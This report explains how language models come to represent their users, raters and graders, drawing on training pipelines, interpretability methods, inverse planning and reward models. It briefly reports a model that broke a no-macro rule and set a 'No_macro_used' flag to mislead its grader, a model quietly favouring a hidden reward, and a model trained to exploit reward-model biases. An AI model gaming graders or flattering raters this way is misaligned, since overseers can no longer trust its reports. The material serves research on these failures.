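# How language models learn models of their users and raters from feedback

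## Users, raters and graders, and what a language model sees of them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further on example answers and then on scores. The model is exposed, nearly always indirectly, to the people who wrote its training text, the contractors who write and judge answers, and the users who type in questions. Researchers have found signs that it represents some of these people internally. This matters because an answer fitted to the person who judges it can differ from one that would help the user.

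A *user* is a person who talks to the deployed language model. A *rater* is a person whose judgments of answers are used in training. A *grader* is whatever assigns the score in training or testing, which may be a network trained on ratings, a set of software tests, or another language model. One person can be both a user and a rater, and much grading happens with no person present.

### The people behind each stage of training

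In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes documents as sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The people involved at this stage are the writers, most of whom were not writing for a machine. The network has no separate file on any of them and can learn about them only from the text, through clues such as a byline, a spelling habit, or what an author assumes the reader already knows. A forum thread can reveal a lot, since it holds a question, hints of how much the asker understands, a reply pitched at that level, and often the asker's reaction. Anything the network can work out about the asker helps it predict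 the reply. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information, but this presumably affects facts about named individuals far more than patterns in how beginners write.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses example answers. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the team built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Most prompts in the project came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and the team filtered these for personally identifiable information. The contractors wrote some of the other prompts themselves. At this stage the network receives only a prompt and an answer, with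 no information about the contractor's background or reasons except where they affect the writing. When a prompt came from a customer, contractors were told to infer what the customer wanted and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear, so these examples contain one person's guess about what another wanted.

In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from human feedback, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model then generated answers to about 31,000 prompts for which contractors had provided no judgments. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

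This process preserves very little information about the rater. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. It has no input for who gave the rating, how long they spent, or whether they checked the facts. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, and they found that contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The contractors also could not see the setting in which a customer would use the answer. The score also reflects the judgments of researchers who never rated answers but wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. For example, InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility. If they were right, an instruction that the language model never saw changed its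 behaviour through the score.

Human raters are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Users can contribute too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company may train on a chat if the user has clicked a feedback button, such as thumbs up or down, or has otherwise chosen to allow it. This leaves open whether the click itself becomes a score or only allows the chat to be used as training text, which makes a large difference to what the model could learn about the user.

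The last stage replaces the rater's opinion with an automatic check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, contrasts preference tuning, where the judge is learned from people, with reinforcement learning against a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check on the answer to an arithmetic problem. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, describes such verifiable rewards as the dominant method for teaching reasoning. For answers that no program can check, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. In a typical set-up, *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions, using machine-generated rubrics for the reward, and then scored it on 500 further questions using expert-written rubrics.

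Automatic grading still depends on a person who wrote the test or rubric, or the data from which a machine learned to write one. That person may have finished the work months earlier and never sees the language model's answers. The model receives only a pass or fail, or a total score. This result is free of a rater's impatience or taste, but it is still affected by anything the person forgot to check.

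### A buggy function, and three things called models

Suppose a novice programmer asks a language model to confirm that a function correctly returns the median of a list. The function picks out the middle element without sorting the list first, so it works on the sorted example the novice tried but fails on most other lists. Suppose the same request also appears in training, where a rater reads the model's answer without running the code. The function would fail a hidden test that uses an unsorted list.

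A warm, confident "yes" might please the novice and get past the rater, but it would fail the test. The helpful answer points out the missing sort, and whether that answer gets the highest score depends on who or what is scoring it.

The word "model" refers to three different things in this case. One is the reward model, a separate network that the novice never deals with. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is usually built by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into one score. If the reward model's training data came from raters who did not run code, it will tend to give high scores to answers that merely look right.

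The *user model* is the language model's internal representation of the person asking. It might amount to "a beginner who thinks the function works and hopes to hear that it does". The *grader model* is its internal representation of who or what will score the answer and what earns a high score. It might amount to "someone will read this and not run it" or "a hidden test will run this". Either representation could be detailed, faint, wrong, or missing. The grader model can be wrong because the language model has no access to the reward model's parameters and has to learn about the grader from other sources.

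A language model that tells the novice "yes" may represent the novice's hopes or a careless rater. It may instead represent neither and agree because training made it tend to agree, or it may have missed the bug. Behaviour alone rarely distinguishes these explanations, so telling them apart usually requires looking inside the network.

### Reading the activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers call a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list a *direction* in activation space.

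The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and trained a probe on the twelfth layer's activations to tell them apart. After some preprocessing, the probe classified 94% of unambiguous test statements correctly. A researcher looking for a user model would instead use conversations with novices and experts. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with expertise, such as message length.

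A researcher can find a direction by computing a contrastive vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) computed one for Claude Opus 4.6, using a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control prompt. In steering, the researcher adds the vector to the activations, or subtracts it, while the network is running and observes what changes. If subtracting a "novice" direction changed the reply about the buggy function, that would be causal evidence, which a probe cannot give. The experiment also has to include a random vector for comparison, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb the output.

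All of this requires the researcher to know beforehand what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which removes that requirement. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that writes a short description of a single activation $h$ and a reconstructor that produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, so the more of the activation's information a description preserves, the better it scores. The trained versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when the context allows an inference.

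The verbalizer's descriptions also contain false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. False claims about the input appeared at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were more trustworthy than specific details, and a claim that recurred over neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. These patterns come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but claims about what the network is representing can't be checked in the same way. The verbalizer is a full language model and could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain, so there is good reason to treat its output as a source of hypotheses.

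Steering is one way to check the decoded descriptions. In a toy experiment, the same team asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at one token. This increased the share of odd answers by more than a random vector could. However, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and it did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

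### Three routes in

A language model could learn about people from text, from scores, or from the conversation. These three hypotheses lead to different predictions.

If a network's knowledge of its users and raters comes from text, the network should have that knowledge before it receives any scores. Example answers count as text here, because the network also learns from them by prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced one case to such examples. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language, and the decoded descriptions suggested that the network represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before the reply began. The team found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A network can also learn a model of its graders from text.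 In an earlier experiment that the paper revisits, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later decoded the model's activations, some of the descriptions named the study.

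A single score contains almost no information about the rater, but tens of thousands together might contain a good deal. If a network learns about its raters from scores, the representation should change during reinforcement learning and differ between networks trained against different graders. A weaker version of this hypothesis seems at least as plausible, in which scores add no information about people and only make the network rely more on what it had already learned. Then a probe would detect the novice's inexperience equally well before and after the scoring stage, but steering along the same direction would have a bigger effect afterwards.

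In one transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the task forbade macros, but the model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The decoded descriptions referred to a presumed grader whom the variable might mislead. This is decent evidence that the network was using a model of a grader during training, but it doesn't show whether the network learned about graders from scores or from reading about them.

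The conversation is the easiest route to test, because the parameters can stay fixed. If only the user's words change, the representation should change too. For example, a probe for expertise should give a different reading once the supposed novice mentions ten years of professional programming. A prompt can also give the network information about its grader, as the line of code rewarding even numbers did. What the network learns this way does not last beyond the conversation unless the developer later trains on the chat.

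These routes can combine. A model could learn from pretraining what beginners are like, infer from the pasted function that this user is one, and tell the user that the function works because raters who did not run the code scored that answer highly for beginners during training.

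## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

When a user pastes in a function they wrote and a language model treats them as a beginner who hopes to hear that it works, the model has inferred what the user knows and wants from what they did. This is inverse inference, which means working back from behaviour to the goals and beliefs that would explain it. Cognitive scientists study how people do this with one another, and computer scientists have tried to build machines that do it. Their work shows that these inferences depend heavily on assumptions. It spells out which assumptions a conclusion needs and how strongly a piece of behaviour supports it, so it gives a standard for judging a language model's guesses about a user.

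### Planning in reverse

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed participants a triangle moving around a simple map. The triangle stood for a hungry student on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck is not on the map, so they could not have reached this answer with a rule such as "people want whatever they walk towards".

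To explain the judgement, Baker and colleagues begin with a forward model, an account of how mental states produce actions. The student combines what he can see with what he already believed, then picks the moves that should get him a meal he likes in few steps. The model gives each truck a value for him and subtracts a small amount for each step. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything.

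The observer then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires}\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{beliefs, desires})\times P(\text{beliefs, desires})$$

The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable these actions would be if the student had these beliefs and desires. The second, the prior, is how plausible that combination was before he moved. A student who liked Korean food best would probably have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the second. The whole walk is likely only if he preferred something else and thought it might be around the corner. The full model also includes what the student sees and the actual situation, so an observer can use it to learn about the world. If the student goes around the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes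 better than the Korean one.

The team compared this model with versions that lacked one part. One version assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, so it could not represent a false expectation. Another ignored the effort of walking, so a detour gave little evidence of what the student wanted or believed. A third model left out mental states and predicted participants' ratings directly from features of the student's motion. The full model closely matched people's judgements, and the comparisons showed that each part contributed.

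*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents an earlier and simpler version. The characters in its mazes can see everything, so there are only goals to infer, not mistaken beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe inverse planning as the reverse of applying the principle of rationality, which is the expectation that people take efficient means to their ends, given what they believe. They also compare it to inverse reinforcement learning, which computer scientists had developed for machines.

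Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) addressed the reverse problem of finding the reward functions that would make an agent's behaviour optimal, given a description of its environment. They could characterise the full set of these functions, but it was far too large to identify a single reward function. It always includes the function that gives zero everywhere, since this makes all behaviour equally good. To narrow the set, they added their own criteria, favouring reward functions under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin and penalising large rewards.

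Baker and colleagues describe inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour as an ill-posed problem, and say that solving it requires strong prior knowledge about what minds contain.

### How much two choices reveal

People also slip, get distracted and click the wrong button. If the forward model assumed perfect choice, one slip would rule out the correct explanation for good. Most work in this field therefore uses a noisy-rational choice rule, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

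$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{e^{\beta U_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U_g(a')}}$$

Here $U_g(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to someone with goal $g$, and the sum runs over all the options. $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose what is best for them. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost never err.

Suppose the novice programmer has fixed the missing sort and now asks for help with two more functions. For each function, the language model offers one fix that is easier to read and another that runs faster, and the novice picks the readable one. Assume the novice's goal is either readable code or fast code, and that both are equally likely before the novice makes any choices. The fix that serves the goal is worth 1 and the other is worth 0.

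With $\beta=2$, someone who wants readable code picks the readable fix with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 88%, and someone who wants speed picks it about 12% of the time. Each choice of the readable fix multiplies the odds that the novice wants readable code by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Two choices bring the odds to roughly 55 to 1, a probability of 98%. With $\beta=0.5$, the same two choices together multiply the odds by only $e$, about 2.7, and the probability is 73%. The novice's choices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the observer's assumption about how reliably novices choose what they want.

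Uncertainty about the novice's beliefs also weakens the conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the novice mistakenly thinks the readable fix is the faster one. A novice who wants speed and has this false belief will choose just like one who wants readable code. With $\beta=2$, the probability of the "readable" goal after two choices falls from 98% to about 82%. More choices of the same kind can't raise it above about 83%, because a preference for readable code and a stable misunderstanding lead to the same choices. A sentence from the novice explaining the choice might distinguish the two.

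It isn't obvious how to set $\beta$. Baker and colleagues fitted it to their participants' judgements in the 2017 study, so it captures how much error observers allow for, not how often hungry students really take a wrong turn. There is some evidence that people do allow for error. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave players of a treasure-hunt game a small penalty for each step they spent watching another character. The players watched for slightly longer than a model built on the noisy-rational rule would have. The team tentatively suggests that players suspected the character's last move might have been a mistake.

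### Can behaviour separate wants from mistakes?

The novice's choices alone can't determine their reliability, $\beta$, because the choice rule depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in value. Suppose they pick the readable fix 88 times in 100. A novice with $\beta=2$ who values readability at 1 would do this, but so would one with $\beta=4$ who values it at a half. Even a negative $\beta$ fits, since someone who wants fast code but reliably picks the option that is worse for them ($\beta=-2$) would also take the readable fix 88% of the time. This last explanation is implausible, but the choices alone can't rule it out.

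Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They first split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the agent's biases, blind spots and mistakes. An explanation fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces the observed behaviour.

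The next premise is that an observer can learn at most how the agent behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know even the agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that policy. For example, if someone claims that the novice wants slow, unreadable code above all else, there is a pattern of errors that would make a person with this wish behave exactly as the novice does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any hypothesis about what the agent wants.

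When many theories fit the evidence, the usual remedy is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One pairs a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. Another pairs a perfectly anti-rational planner with the opposite reward. In a third, the planner ignores rewards and just carries out the policy, so the agent wants nothing. Each takes barely more information to write down than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation is likely to be more complicated, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors, and the policy does not contain that information.

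They conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions that no amount of behaviour can supply. The rival explanations predict the same behaviour but imply different ways for an assistant to help. The assistant should offer more readable code if that is what the novice wants, but push back if the novice wants speed and keeps choosing badly.

The mathematics seems sound to me as far as it goes, which leaves two assumptions to dispute, that an observer has only behaviour to work from and that general simplicity is the only guide the observer may use.

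People can still infer goals from behaviour because they share strong assumptions about human psychology. Nobody watching the student considers that he might hate Mexican food and be terrible at avoiding it. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of six to twelve months already expected a moving figure to take the efficient route to its goal, even after the surroundings changed. An observer who gives the anti-rational planner a prior probability near zero can ignore it in practice, but the theoretical problem remains because that prior doesn't come from the behaviour. Shared assumptions also help least in the cases most relevant to this report. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to every flattering answer. An observer who assumes the user is nearly rational will conclude that the user wants flattery, while one who considers flattery a common human weakness will conclude that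 the user keeps falling for it. Both views of human nature are common, and the user's ratings are consistent with either.

Another reply is to look at more than choices. The novice might switch from the readable fix to the fast one after seeing how long each takes to run, which suggests that the first choice was a mistake. The switch is still behaviour, so the complete policy already includes it, and it is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people choose better when they know more. That assumption is much safer than assuming general rationality. Evidence about how a brain reaches its decisions adds information that the policy lacks, because different mechanisms can produce the same actions, but someone still has to decide which part of the mechanism counts as a want.

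The observer can also ask people what they want. A language model can do this easily, and a question such as "do you care more about speed or readability?" would usually reveal the novice's preference faster than watching ten more choices. An answer is still a piece of behaviour, so interpreting it requires assumptions about when people are honest and know their own minds. Those assumptions can fail, but people have a lot of experience of when they do. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out a method that establishes what people want from behaviour alone. It leaves open how much can be inferred with modest assumptions, which are probably enough for questions like which fix a novice prefers.

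### Adding a language model

A more mundane problem with inverse planning is that someone has to build the model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) points out that every such model so far covers a particular agent in a particular task, such as a student among food trucks. None captures the general theory that people bring to a new situation. The paper, co-written by Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who helped create inverse planning, proposes a small programming language with terms such as "knows" and "wants", in which a researcher can write a model for each new case.

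Another remedy is to use a language model, which has been trained on text about many situations and can propose goals that nobody listed in advance. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model generates hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action under each hypothesis. An ordinary calculation outside the model then applies Bayes' rule.

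The main test resembles the food truck experiment. A character passes an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one although a Mexican one is open. This suggests that the character likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given 20 hypotheses, the combined system assigned this ranking a probability of 48.4%. The same language model, GPT-4o, assigned it 1.2% when asked directly. Two other prompting methods assigned increasing probability to the character liking Chinese food best, apparently because the character ended up eating at the Chinese restaurant.

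In a more open-ended test, a woman named Alice makes four meal choices, but illness or a lack of options dictates three of them. The combined system assigned a 37% probability to her true preference, Thai and Indian food, against 5% for the direct approach, which mostly concluded that she liked plain or comfort food. The combined system did better because it estimates what Alice would have done in each situation under each hypothesis about her tastes. If she would have eaten soup under every hypothesis, her eating it is not evidence for any of them.

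Gelpí and colleagues also had seven language models do the final calculation themselves. Only the three more capable models gave results that correlated significantly with an ideal calculation, whereas all seven did when ordinary arithmetic was used for that step. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper contrast. In its system, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the instructions and pictures and writes a formal description of the environment and the agent, and a separate program does the inverse planning. On the original food-truck scenes, the system's ratings of the student's beliefs had a correlation of 0.80 with those of human observers. When the language model was given the same formal description and produced the ratings itself, the correlation was 0.03. So in this case the language model could describe the situation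 well but was poor at inferring beliefs from that description.

OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that reasons before answering, reached 0.52 on the same ratings without such help. It also slightly outscored the full system on a few other tasks, including one about how difficult an astronaut finds different kinds of terrain. These scores measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the agent.

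### What explicit inference gains, and what it costs

The fairest comparisons change only the method and keep the same language model. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports several that test AutoToM. This system has a language model propose hypotheses about beliefs and goals, then weighs them by inverse planning. The tests use household questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about a person searching an apartment for an object, and gridworld questions about which coloured blocks a character means to bring together. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

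| Task | Language model | Asked directly | With explicit inference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants: probability on the best hypothesis | GPT-4o | 1.2% | 48.4% | Gelpí and colleagues |
| MMToM-QA, goal questions only | GPT-4 | 34.0% | 67.5% | Gelpí and colleagues |
| Household questions | GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 76.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Household questions | Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
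| Gridworld questions | GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 57.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gridworld questions | Gemini-3-Flash | 68.0% | 47.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

Explicit inference usually helps, though how much varies widely. GPT-4 scored 34% on the goal questions, well below chance, while people scored 74.0%. On one type of goal question, where the person's beliefs have changed along the way, GPT-4 got 2.7% right, which means it was responding to something relevant but drawing the wrong conclusion from it almost every time. The combined system scored 80.4% on that type.

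AutoToM has less room to improve newer models. When GPT-5.2 reasoned at length before answering the household questions, it scored 73.5%, close to the 76.5% it scored with AutoToM. Gemini-3-Flash's drop in the gridworld is probably due to a difference in input. AutoToM cannot take images, so it worked from a written transcript, while the model on its own saw the picture.

A larger language model can improve the likelihoods, which are estimates of how probable each action would be under each hypothesis. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used models of up to 405 billion parameters for this. They trained only a small model on household behaviour, then used how training changed its estimates to adjust those of the large model. The system scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, against 93.0% for people.

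In the MindZero comparison, running AutoToM on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, raised its score on the household questions from 42.8% to 54.7%, but took about 16 times as much computation as asking the model directly. Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM out of their live assistance tests because it was too slow.

MindZero tries to pay this cost once, during training. It trains a small language model to watch someone act and put out several hypotheses $m_i$ about their mental state, with a probability $q_i$ for each. The reward is

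$$R=\sum_i q_i\log\big[P(a\mid m_i,s)\,P(m_i)\big]-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

where $a$ is what the person did and $s$ is the situation. The first sum pays for hypotheses that were plausible beforehand and make the observed actions likely. The second pays for keeping several possibilities open. Nobody has to label the person's true mental state. After training, the model gives its hypotheses in one pass. On the household questions Qwen3-4B rose to 72.7%, at little more than the cost of asking directly.

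One purpose of the prior $P(m_i)$ is to stop the model from proposing goals such as wanting every object in the kitchen, which would make almost any action look sensible. This is a small example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and, as they would expect, solving it requires an assumption from outside the behaviour. Another language model supplies that assumption by judging whether a goal makes sense in a household.

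Zhang and colleagues then used the inferred goals to steer a helper that fetches things before anyone asks. In the gridworld, the larger of their two trained models sped up the task by 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. The comparison somewhat favours MindZero, because its prompt stated that the character always goes for the nearest object first and the other models' prompts did not. The simulated characters were also built to follow short paths to their goals with occasional random moves, so the assumption that they are nearly rational was close to true.

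A study with 12 student volunteers is a better test, since real people don't always move directly toward their goals. Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero sped up household tasks by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. Gemini-3-Flash, which was only asked for the person's goal, sped them up by 23.4%, but its difference from MindZero was not statistically significant. Training made a small, cheap model perform about as well as a much stronger one.

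Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting the next word teaches forward prediction and doesn't explicitly teach a model to infer the mental state behind an action. That describes the objective fairly, but ordinary pretraining could still teach some of this inference indirectly, because understanding the writer's mind helps predict the next word. The weak scores of untrained models show that these models often fail to report a good inference when asked, but the scores are poor evidence about what the network represents internally.

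In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour without modelling goals or beliefs. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed moves. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, with a small allowance for moves that a program fails to predict. The team asked ten people to act out routines in a gridworld, such as patrolling the walls or collecting blocks of one colour, and tried to predict several of their moves ahead. ROTE got 32.9% right, compared with 17.6% for a language model asked directly and 15.6% for AutoToM. The set-up suits programs because the researchers had first written the routines as code. Human predictors still did better on tasks with a clear aim, such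 as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

Writing the programs is slow, but running them takes almost no time, so the average time per prediction falls as ROTE predicts further ahead. ROTE also doesn't need to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, because a program can predict a person's next move without determining whether it is a good one. This may be enough for an assistant that only has to stay out of someone's way, but it would not settle whether the assistant should give the novice the readable fix again or argue for the fast one.

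All of these systems work best where someone can list the possible actions in advance, which isn't possible in a chat. For Alice's meals, Gelpí and colleagues had the language model propose six likely actions at each step and then measured how closely her real choice resembled each one. This worked, but the result depends on which actions the model proposes, and they warn that its hypotheses may be stereotypes. If every hypothesis about the novice assumes that beginners don't care about speed, inference with Bayes' rule can't conclude that this one does.

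## Reward models: what ratings reveal about the people who give them

Training a reward model is a form of inverse inference that leaves out most of the rater's mental state. The developer works backward from the answers raters chose to scores that would explain those choices. Observers could infer that the student among the food trucks had expected a truck he didn't find, but a reward model's single number can't separately represent what a rater expected. If a rater misread the answer, was exhausted, or has unusual tastes, the effect is mixed into that number with everything else that influenced the choice.

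### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Given a prompt $x$ and two answers, the probability that a rater picks A over B is

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. This is the noisy-rational choice rule for two options, with the scores already multiplied by the reliability $\beta$. During training, the developer adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

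The formula has no term for who is choosing, so it treats all the ratings as if they came from one rater. The scores depend on the full text of the prompt and the answers, which assumes that the rater understood all of it. A given pair of answers also gets the same probability whether the rater has just started work or is finishing a shift of distressing material. Developers know that real raters aren't like this, but when the assumptions fail, the effects of raters' differences, misunderstandings and states of mind end up in the scores.

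### One wrong choice, three explanations

Take the novice's median function again, the one with the missing sort. One answer says confidently that the function works, and the other points out the error. A rater picks the confident wrong answer. Perhaps the rater values correctness and saw the error, but clicked the wrong button. Perhaps the rater values correctness and missed the error. Or perhaps the rater simply likes confident answers. With some made-up but reasonable numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

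| Explanation | Prior | Chance of this choice | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values correctness, saw the error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Values correctness, missed the error | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Values confidence | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.50, gives the posteriors. If the same rater makes a second choice of the same kind, the probability of a slip falls to about 1%, and the other explanations rise to 59% and 40%. These two stay at the 3 to 2 ratio that the observer assumed at the start, however many more such choices the rater makes, because both predict the same choices.

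The developer could learn more about what the rater values by showing them the output of a failed test after the first choice and asking again. Suppose a rater who values correctness then picks the right answer nine times in ten, while one who values confidence does so one time in ten. If the rater switches to the right answer, the probability that they value correctness rises from 64% to 94%.

An ordinary reward model is trained without this kind of follow-up. If the priors are treated as shares of a crowd, half the raters see the error, 30% miss it and 20% like confidence, so the confident wrong answer wins half of the comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is zero, so the right and wrong answers earn the same reward, although 80% of the raters value correctness. Since 50% is the correct forecast of what the next rater will choose, this example shows that a reward model can predict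 ratings perfectly and still be a poor guide to what the raters want.

### Pooling people who disagree

The assumption of a single pooled rater is the easiest to relax, at least in theory. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare ordinary practice to imagining a single user with the whole population's average preferences. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A language model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. If everyone's preference was firm and the developer could know who was asking before choosing, everyone could get the answer they prefer.

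Their alternative gives each person $h$ a separate reward function built from shared parts:

$$r_h(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y),\,w_h\rangle$$

The features $\phi$ describe an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ and are the same for everybody. The weights $w_h$ record how much person $h$ likes or dislikes each feature. The network learns both together from ratings labeled with anonymous rater numbers, so raters never have to explain their criteria. For a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which takes a handful of comparisons.

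Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on the difference between a reward model's error on its training ratings and its error across the population. If the number of raters is fixed, collecting more ratings from them can lower the bound only to a certain level. For a fixed number of ratings, the bound is tightest when each rating comes from a new person sampled from the population. This is a reason for caution about projects like InstructGPT, which relied on about 40 contractors.

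The team tested the idea on synthetic raters, each set to like or dislike each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from an unfamiliar rater, the method correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. This difference is probably weak evidence about realistic users, because a language model would not have learned to expect people to combine a taste for adverbs with a dislike of long answers.

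The team also took an ordinary reward model, trained without rater numbers, and refitted only its last layer to each new person. The refitted models did no better than the original. The features the network had learned from pooled ratings apparently did not capture how these raters differed, so that information was already missing before the last layer.

The experiment whose raters most resembled real people used publicly available reward models to stand in for groups of people. When these models disagreed substantially about an example, the individual method usually matched or beat the pooled one. None of the experiments collected ratings directly from people, who probably differ from one another more than these group averages do but are also less consistent than synthetic raters.

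Modeling each rater separately would not show which explanation is right in the median function example. A rater who misses coding errors and one who likes confidence would both get a large weight on confident answers to coding questions. Their weights could differ if the comparisons also covered topics where the first rater spots mistakes, but that difference would come from the variety of the comparisons rather than from modeling the raters separately.

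### Whose opinions end up in the scores

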